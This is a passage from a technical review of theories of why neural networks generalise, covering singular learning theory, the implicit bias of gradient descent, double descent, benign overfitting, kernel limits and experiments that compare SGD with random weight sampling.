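Vaintrob conceded the error in the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* but said the underlying problem remains. The correction weakens the example considerably. If the effective λ grows like $(\log n)^2$, a limit 11 times lower is reachable when $\log n$ is about 3.4 times smaller, so a required sample of $10^{34}$ would shrink to about $10^{10}$. Gerraty also disputed how general the example is. For two-layer linear networks and some ReLU networks, λ does not depend on the width once the network is wide enough, so Vaintrob's argument gives no reason for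 the required sample to grow exponentially with width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. Neither the correction nor Gerraty's objection shows that Watanabe's formula is accurate for a large network at the sample sizes people use.

In the earlier exchange with Skalse, Murfet argued that only experiments can settle when an asymptotic formula applies. He had found that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in small models, but he considered the question open for language models. Vaintrob thinks the quantity that researchers estimate from trained networks measures the volume of good weights at a given tolerance, which matters for generalisation whether or not a singularity produces that volume. In his example, the effective complexity at realistic sample sizes is lower than the true λ, so the learner generalises better than the limiting formula predicts.

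### The learning coefficient as a code length

Description length links λ to simplicity more directly. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) extends it to singular models. A two-part code first describes the weights to a limited precision, then describes the data using the model with those weights. The paper proves that there is one such code whose excess length for large $n$ involves the local learning coefficient.

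The volume formula suggests why λ appears. Weights whose expected loss is within $1/n$ of the best add only about one nat to the total loss over $n$ examples, so specifying them more precisely is not worthwhile. Picking out this region from the prior takes about $\lambda\log n$ nats, the same as the complexity penalty in the free energy. The penalty of 46 nats for the tanh network with 100 neurons therefore corresponds to describing its weights in about 66 bits.

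The receiver of such a message must already know the architecture and the prior. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, these belong to the vantage point. Turning the message into a self-contained program means adding a description of the architecture and the prior, and a commenter on Skalse's post used this to limit how far any parameter-function map can favour complex functions. Suppose a program of $K(M)$ bits describes the map and the prior, and random weights produce the function $f$ with probability $P(f)$. Then one can describe $f$ in about $K(M)+\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ cannot be much larger than that, so up to a constant factor

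$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{K(M)-K(f)}.$$

If the map takes 1,000 bits to describe, a function that needs 5,000 bits has a prior probability of at most about $2^{-4000}$. A very complicated function can be probable only if the map's description is also long, for example because someone wrote that function into the one-parameter model in place of $x^4$.

The inequality prevents a simple map from giving much probability to complex functions, but the map may also give very little to some simple ones. Both Skalse's polynomials and neural networks satisfy it. The commenter concluded that the real question is why networks give non-negligible probability to more of the useful simple functions than other models do, and that neither Skalse's explanation nor singular learning theory answers it. In the one-parameter model, both functions have short programs, and the difference in λ amounts to only about 6.6 bits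 after a million examples, which is small enough that changing the programming language could reverse which function counts as simpler.

A small λ also does not guarantee a short description, because $\lambda\log n$ leaves out the bits needed to locate the right region of weights. A network whose neurons switch abruptly between 0 and 1 can illustrate this, although it falls outside Watanabe's assumption of an analytic loss. If every weight setting in some region computes the true function exactly, and that region holds $2^{-5000}$ of the prior, then the set of weights within the tolerance eventually stops shrinking as the tolerance tightens. λ is therefore zero, yet locating the region takes 5,000 bits. The free energy formula includes those bits in its bounded remainder.

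## Models that can be solved exactly

Singular learning theory predicts which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers, but networks train by gradient descent. In linear models, and in wide networks that behave like them, we can calculate which function gradient descent selects and how well it predicts. The calculations show that fitting noisy data perfectly can do little harm to predictions, but only when the inputs have a suitable distribution.

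### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has one training example, $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it perfectly. Each step of gradient descent on half the squared error adds the product of the step size, the remaining error and the input (1, 2) to the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from zero reaches (0.5, 1), which predicts 2.5, and the second reaches (0.75, 1.5), which predicts 3.75. Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). Because every step is a multiple of the input, the weights stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), which contains only one perfect fit. That fit also has the smallest sum of squared weights of any perfect fit, 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

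The same reasoning works for $n$ examples and $p>n$ weights. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero ends at a combination $\hat w$ of them. Any other perfect fit is $\hat w+v$, where $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, so its squared length is $|\hat w|^2+|v|^2$. Gradient descent therefore reaches the *minimum-norm* solution,

$$\hat w=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,$$

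where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, which we assume are linearly independent. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that this is also the limit of ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, as the penalty goes to zero. From any other starting point, gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to where it started.

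Changing the parametrisation changes which solution training favours. If each weight is written as a square, $w_i=u_i^2$, and the $u_i$ are trained in very small steps from a common starting value of 0.01, training ends near (0.016, 2.49) instead of (1, 2). Each $u_i$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input, so the second weight becomes much larger than the first and accounts for nearly all of the fit. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe a 2017 theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues that covers this case. If the trained weights approach a limit as the starting value shrinks to zero, and that limit fits the data, then it minimises the sum of the weights instead of the sum of their squares. In the example the limit is (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input. Under further assumptions, a similar result holds for a product of two matrices,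 where training favours low-rank solutions.

### The largest margin

Classifiers usually train on log loss, which has no minimum when some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling such weights always lowers the loss, so they grow forever, and only their direction affects the predicted labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the direction. For a linear classifier with labels $y_i=\pm1$, any starting weights and a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

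$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w |w|^2\ \text{ subject to } y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\text{ for all }i,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat w$ is the *maximum-margin* solution. Among boundaries through the origin, its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Log loss has this effect because an example with a score of $m=y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. An example with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the direction alone, and the influence of the starting weights slowly fades. After $t$ steps, the loss shrinks like $1/t$, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like $1/\log t$. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss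 falls about a thousandfold but that distance only halves. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why training can keep improving predictions long after the model classifies every training example correctly.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links the theorem to generalisation through classical margin bounds, which guarantee a low test error for classifiers with a large margin. The guarantee depends on the data, since gradient descent finds the largest margin available and that margin may be small. The preference also depends on the algorithm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin based on the weights' absolute values, and adaptive methods such as Adam have a different preference.

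A similar result holds for deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. According to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li proved this in 2020 and saw a smoothed version of the margin keep growing in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR.

### Double descent

Knowing the selected function makes it possible to calculate its error. Hastie and colleagues take linear data $y=x\cdot\beta+\text{noise}$, where the $p$ inputs are independent with variance 1, the true weights have squared length $r^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. As $n$ and $p$ grow with a fixed ratio $\gamma=p/n$, the expected squared error of the minimum-norm solution, beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches

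$$R(\gamma)=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2mm] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

The table gives values for $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 5.

| Parameters per example | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
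| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 3.67 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.24 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 0.02 | 4.92 |

The error peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. There, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it has to reproduce the noise exactly. Some combinations of inputs hardly vary within the sample, so reproducing the noise can take enormous weights. With more parameters, many settings fit perfectly, and the smallest has less extreme weights. Its expected squared length is 14.5 at 1.1 parameters per example and 3.5 at two. But this solution also misses more of the signal as parameters are added, because it can use only the $n$ directions, out of $p$, that the training inputs span.

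In this example the error after the peak never falls as low as the lowest error before it, and a well-chosen ridge penalty does better at every ratio. The outcome changes if the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden variables that also determine $y$, because each additional input then adds information about those variables. For natural settings, Hastie and colleagues find that the error keeps falling as parameters are added beyond the peak, and that with very many parameters the best ridge penalty is zero. Double descent thus occurs even in a linear model, in line with Wilson's argument.

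Lavie and colleagues give an example in which the architecture supplies a useful preference. They fit noisy data with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. In the usual scaling, the tenth-degree polynomial has a mean square only 1/21 that of the constant. Matching the constant's size takes a coefficient about 4.6 times as large, so the minimum-norm solution uses low degrees where possible. They varied the strength of this preference and added up the test error over three target functions. With fewer polynomials than examples, the strength made no difference, but the number of polynomials needed careful tuning. The strength did matter well past the peak in test error, where almost any number of polynomials worked about equally well.

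### When fitting noise does little harm

*Benign overfitting* means fitting noisy labels perfectly while predicting almost as well as possible. Suppose 1,000 training inputs have variance 1 in each of ten directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 100,000 others. The target depends only on the ten strong directions, and the labels contain noise. The part of an input in the weak directions, its tail, has a squared length of about 10, but the dot product of two different tails is typically about 0.03.

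The model can fit an error of 1 on one training example by adding a tenth of that example's tail to its weights. This changes the prediction for that example by 1 but the prediction for a new input by only about 0.003. Over 1,000 examples with errors of random sign, the changes to the new prediction add up to about 0.1. Squaring this gives 0.01, so fitting the noise adds a squared error of about 1% of the noise variance.

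The tails also regularise the useful weights. When the tails absorb an error $e$, the squared length of the weights grows by about $e^2/10$, so the minimum-norm solution in effect minimises the squared errors of the strong part plus 10 times its squared weights. This is ridge regression with a penalty of 10, which here shrinks the useful weights by about 1%. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this *self-induced regularisation*. The penalty comes from the distribution of the inputs, and the preference for small weights comes from gradient descent.

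Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, give general conditions. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the input covariance, which are the variances in perpendicular directions. After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, they measure the effective number of the rest in two ways:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

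Choose the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. The error from fitting noise is then, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\Big).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k$ weights, and the second is the error from fitting noise in the remaining directions. In the example, $k=10$ and $R_k=100{,}000$, so each term is 0.01. With only 2,000 weak directions, the second term would be 0.5. The total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue must also be small compared with $n$, or the solution will distort the useful weights.

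These requirements are in tension because the weak directions must be numerous but their total variance must stay small. For a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, with eigenvalues that follow $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and every direction carries a little independent noise. When overfitting isn't benign, it can be *tempered*, meaning it clearly hurts predictions but leaves them roughly right, or *catastrophic*, as at the peak of double descent.

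The conditions also explain why bounds that ignore the input distribution cannot establish benign overfitting. Such a bound would have to hold even if the test inputs were the training inputs, relabelled with fresh noise. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point out that in that case a function that fits the noise in the training labels perfectly has an excess error equal to the noise variance, however many training examples there are.

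### Wide networks as kernel methods

The linear results carry over to a network whose weights barely move during training. Near the starting weights $w_0$, the network's output is approximately

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is a linear model in the weight changes, with the initial gradients as inputs. If the initial output is close to zero, gradient descent finds the smallest change in the weights that fits the data. The result is a *kernel method*, which predicts by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples, $f(x)=\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)$. The similarity $K(x,x')$, called the *neural tangent kernel*, is the dot product of the initial gradients at $x$ and $x'$. Training in this way is called *lazy*.

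Lazy training is common in theories of very wide networks, where each of many weights changes only slightly. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) argues that the cause is the scale of the output more than the number of weights. For example, the model $c\,(w^2-1)$ has a single weight. It starts at $w=1$ with an output of zero and must reach an output of 1. If $c=1$, the weight must move to 1.41, and the gradient changes by 41%. If $c=100$, the weight moves only to 1.005, and the gradient changes by 0.5%, so the linear approximation is nearly exact. The paper shows that essentially any model whose initial output is near zero can train lazily if we scale up its output enough.

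### A smooth part and narrow spikes

In high dimensions, a kernel method can fit noise much as the linear model with many weak directions does. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) summarise the supervised theory in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* before extending it to diffusion models. They consider kernels of the form $K(x,x')=h(x\cdot x'/d)$ for $d$-dimensional inputs and a sample size comparable to $d$.

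Let $h(t)=t+t^3$ and $d=1{,}000$, with 1,000 training examples. An input compared with itself has $t\approx1$, so $t^3$ is also about 1. Two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, with $t$ around 0.03, and $t^3$ is then around 0.00003. The fitted function has two parts:

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\frac{x\cdot x_i}{d}+\sum_i a_i\Big(\frac{x\cdot x_i}{d}\Big)^3.$$

The first sum is linear in $x$. At training example $i$, the second sum is close to $a_i$, because the other terms nearly vanish. An exact fit therefore requires $a_i$ to be close to the linear part's error on that example. At a typical new input, the terms of the second sum are all tiny and usually add up to less than 1% of a typical training error. The function is a linear predictor with a narrow spike at each training point. Because the spikes can correct the linear part's training errors, the linear part behaves as if it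 had a ridge penalty, even though the whole function fits the labels exactly.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin show the separation even more plainly with an old smoothing method that predicts by averaging nearby labels. They use a version whose weights become infinite at the training points, so it fits the training data exactly whether it averages over a wide neighbourhood or a narrow one. Training error therefore can't be used to tell whether the method smooths too much or too little. They conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple part that predicts well with a complex part that achieves the perfect fit. The kernel results prove that this mechanism is possible, but not that trained networks use it.

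### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The smooth part in this example can be no more complicated than a linear function. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit for kernel methods when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and the kernel treats all directions alike. With well over $d^\ell$ examples but well under $d^{\ell+1}$, such a method learns at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can express. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit, including when its penalty goes to zero and it fits the data perfectly.

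With 1,000 inputs, learning quadratic functions takes on the order of a million examples, and learning cubic functions takes on the order of a billion. This holds even for a target as simple as $x_1x_2$, the product of two of the inputs. A learner restricted to those two inputs could estimate it from a handful of examples, but the kernel gives equal weight to all of the roughly half a million pairs of inputs. More layers don't help in the lazy regime, because the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network still has this symmetry under the usual random initialisation.

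Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations with finite networks in 30 and 50 dimensions. On a cubic target, their linearised network did no better than a constant prediction. A network whose first-layer weights the researchers chose using their knowledge of the target did much better. This shows that the full network can represent the function efficiently, but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) finds similar limits in explanations that use random, fixed features. It proves that wide networks can learn polynomials of limited degree, but the required width grows exponentially with the degree, and low-degree polynomials cannot express even one ReLU neuron with large enough weights.

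The lazy regime leaves out *feature learning*, in which training changes the network's internal representation of the input. Real networks often learn features. Lavie and colleagues describe this as a kernel that adapts to the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly. Infinitely wide networks can learn features too if the initial weights are scaled differently. Locality and weight sharing, as in convolutional networks, can also overcome the polynomial limit because they break the symmetry between directions. The sample sizes in the theorem do not transfer directly to photographs, which differ from uniform points on a sphere.

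Some models that learn features can still be solved. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network trained on squared error, with fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. For small enough steps, training first reaches a near-perfect fit, then drifts among the perfect fits towards the one with the least *sharpness*, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. At that solution, all the neurons receive the same input on any given training example, so the network has in effect learned a single feature.

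Two neurons with the activation $z^3+z$ show why. If their outputs must add up to 4 on one example of unit length, the sharpness is 64 when each contributes 2 and about 92 when one contributes 4 and the other nothing. The proof requires at least as many input dimensions as examples, fixed second-layer weights and special activations, which exclude ReLU. It identifies the function that training selects but does not guarantee that this function predicts well.

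### Estimates from trained networks

Two studies from 2026 try to measure in practice the preferences that these models calculate. Trained weights often do not sit exactly at a minimum of the training loss $L$, so *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* assumes that they instead minimise $L$ plus some hidden penalty $R$. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so $\nabla R=-\nabla L$. Since $\nabla L$ can be computed, the researchers can propose a form for $R$ and estimate its strength by regression.

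The method gave the right answer in three tests where the answer was already known. It recovered penalties of intermediate strength that the researchers had added to ReLU networks, and the penalty that theory predicts for linear regression stopped early, after 500 steps. It also reproduced a known effect of finite step sizes, which make gradient descent behave as if it were penalising large gradients.

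Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training. In linear models, it acts much like a penalty on squared weights. In networks trained on MNIST, however, the best-fitting penalty of this kind explained only a small part of the gradient, and retraining with the penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. A preference for small weights therefore describes dropout poorly even in these fairly simple networks, though a more elaborate penalty might do better.

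Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, asked how long the starting weights matter. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with initial weights at 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a reference size, using ten random seeds for each. With a low learning rate and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table shows how the spread in test accuracy depended on the training procedure when each batch had 128 images.

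| Training procedure | Spread across initial scales (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on squared weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, AdamW and Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 |
| Standard recipe: SGD with learning rate 0.1, momentum, a mild weight penalty and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

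A network that predicts $abx$, with two weights $a$ and $b$, can retain a trace of its starting weights after training. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $a^2-b^2$ never changes. When the network learns the function $y=x$, weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) end at (1, 1), while weights that start at (2, 0) end near (2.06, 0.49). A penalty on squared weights makes $a^2-b^2$ decay exponentially. The randomness of finite batches also erodes it, at a rate proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. Das and colleagues add up the rate of erosion from batch randomness over training. For runs at the low learning rate, the total was only 0.0007 over 300 passes and 0.012 over 5,000, which fits the finding that longer training made no difference. They offer these formulas as a guide, not as a theorem about deep networks.

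The standard recipe also gave the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random initial network. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because each spread compares different scales of the initial weights within one architecture, which all share the same parameter-function map. If that map favours simple functions at every scale, the preference could survive training without showing up in the spread.

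## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

In an ordinary training run, the architecture and the training algorithm both influence what a network learns. Random sampling separates their effects by removing the training. A researcher draws all of a network's weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise discards it and draws again. If the networks that pass also predict new data well, the architecture and the distribution of the random weights explain much of the generalisation, but if only trained networks predict well, the training algorithm matters.

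This procedure is a simple form of Bayesian learning. Let $P(f)$ be the function-space prior, the probability that random weights compute the function $f$. Keeping only the networks that fit the training set $S$ gives

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}\ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S,\quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Two functions that both fit keep the odds they had before any data arrived. The experiments therefore have to measure $P(f)$ and then check whether gradient descent finds functions in roughly the same proportions. That check also bears on singular learning theory, which describes a Bayesian learner and not a trained network.

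### Measuring the function-space prior

Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured the prior of a small network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs is a list of 128 outputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

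The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(88.7\,r)$, where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of $2^{128}$. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws, while the average probability of a function is $3\times10^{-39}$. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten of those orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the relation between rank and probability.

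To measure complexity, the researchers wrote out each function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which works like file compression. It scans the string and counts how many new patterns it meets. A constant function contains very few, and a string of coin flips contains many. This count stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. All the common functions had low complexity, and the probabilities stayed below an exponentially falling limit,

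$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is the measured complexity and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. This is a measurable form of the earlier limit on how much probability a simple map can give to a complex function. A map with no bias at all would also satisfy it, so the steep fall is an empirical finding about networks. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability.

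For random weights to produce mostly simple functions, a function's probability must fall steeply with its complexity, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about $2^{40}$, or a trillion, times as many 60-bit functions as 20-bit ones. If probability halves with each bit, the two groups have the same total probability. If it falls by a factor of only $2^{0.75}$ per bit, each 20-bit function is still about a billion times as probable as each 60-bit one, but random weights produce 60-bit functions about a thousand times as often as 20-bit functions.

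### Networks with a weaker bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability does not show that the bias causes good generalisation, since some other property of the network might be responsible. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias in their study of Occam's razor, using tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons on the same seven-input functions. When the random weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, a regime physicists call chaotic.

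When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1, the prior gave nearly equal total probability to every level of complexity. Raising the standard deviation to 8 moved most of the probability to complex functions, though the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from weights drawn in the same way. On simple targets, the chaotic networks (those with a standard deviation of 8) made far more errors on the other 64 inputs and typically found functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

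Larger initial weights also change how gradient descent behaves, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the prior is responsible. A calculation that uses no facts about gradient descent goes some way towards ruling out the other explanation. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, that is about one in 850. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found, then multiplied the average by the prior for that level. The result predicted how complex the functions found by training would be, for both kinds of network and several training set sizes.

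They could not repeat the calculation for images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found only that larger initial weights shifted the prior towards more complex functions and raised the test error. The change in training remains a possible explanation for the higher error on these datasets.

### A million trained networks and a Gaussian process

An earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), compared the two ways of selecting a function on real data. Its co-authors include Joar Skalse, whose criticism of singular learning theory relies on this kind of evidence. The researchers took a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and trained it to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They did this a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from different random weights, and stopped each run when the network first classified every training image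 correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels on 100 test images.

That leaves $2^{100}$ possible functions, of which about one in $10^{25}$ makes three errors or fewer. Random sampling would take far too long to find a network that fits 10,000 images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process instead. As a random network becomes infinitely wide, its outputs approach a Gaussian distribution with known correlations, which makes it easy to draw samples that fit the training data.

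The million Gaussian process samples had an average test error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for SGD. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The agreement also held, though less closely, for convolutional networks, a network that classified film reviews, and optimisers such as Adam. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias.

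The main weakness is that the comparison replaced random sampling with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks, and no real network is infinitely wide. The comparison also used squared error with targets of +1 and −1, so the Gaussian process samples had to come close to those values on the training images. Sampling weights and checking the labels is less strict, because an output of 0.001 passes if the correct label is positive. Testing the original idea requires randomly sampling the weights of finite networks.

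### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried several training methods that use no gradients, including plain random sampling, which they called guess and check. They reported that these methods generalised much as gradient descent did. They explained this with the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. An optimiser would then tend to find a good solution even with no bias of its own.

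Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets. A random labelling matches 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 tries and matches 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Random networks can do better when the labels follow a pattern such networks tend to produce, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of labels.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had started training from weights that were too large. With each method, they produced 2,000 networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, and guess and check reached 82.8%. Weights of this size make the outputs so large that the loss almost vanishes once the labels are correct, so training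 effectively stops. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer in these ReLU networks does not change any predicted label.

Chance accuracy on this task is 50%, so the architecture alone accounts for most of the improvement over chance, but SGD reduces the error rate from about 17% to under 4%. The network has good solutions that random sampling rarely finds. Peleg and Hein also found that the SGD solutions had larger margins. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to large margins in linear classifiers.

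Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check, and the chance that random weights would fit the training data stayed the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, while the accuracy of SGD fell or stayed level, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helps guess and check when the networks being compared have similar normalised losses. Peleg and Hein show that normalising the loss differently reverses this finding. Their conclusions cover two-class problems with at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10.

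### Estimating volumes without waiting for a lucky draw

Statistical physicists face a similar problem when they count extremely rare states of a material. They call the logarithm of a volume its entropy and have methods for estimating it without sampling at random. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that separated points on a spiral. Among weights with zero training error, those in the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

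*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to four tasks. They treated the weights as particles moving under simulated forces and estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume generally matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD, which supports the volume hypothesis. The advantage over SGD was stronger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

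A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), studied networks that could do arithmetic with remainders, then made them memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the large volumes kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with the AdamW optimiser fell to about 75%. Networks that score equally well on a test set can therefore differ in other ways, depending on how they were found.

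The results of Peleg and Hein and of Yang and colleagues seem to conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data was responsible, and they measured volumes for training sets between the two extremes. They gave every weight a value of +1 or −1, so that a volume is simply a number of networks. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang–Landau method estimates it by a random walk through the networks:

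1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and start from some setting of the weights.
2. Flip a few weights, between three and nine in this study, and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor, initially $e$, and add one to its count of visits.
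5. When all pairs have had a similar number of visits, reset the counts and replace the factor with its square root. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among networks with the most common test accuracies. If a thousand times as many networks have 70% test accuracy as 75%, and the estimates are correct, the rule in step 3 accepts a move from 75% to 70% only once in a thousand tries but always accepts the reverse, so the walk visits both accuracies equally often. Incorrect estimates make the walk visit some accuracies too often, and step 4 raises the estimates for those accuracies until the visits even out.

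Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy, exchanged networks between them and joined the resulting curves. The longest run took 645 hours. The number of networks that fit the training set perfectly fell steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so a random draw from these networks would almost certainly land near it. They compared this accuracy with that reached by gradient descent for binary weights, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses the copy's sign as the binary weight.

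The base network had one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights. The deeper one had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had about twice as many weights. The task was to sort images into ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each entry lists the test accuracy in per cent, first for random sampling and then for full-batch gradient descent.

| Data | Network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
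|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
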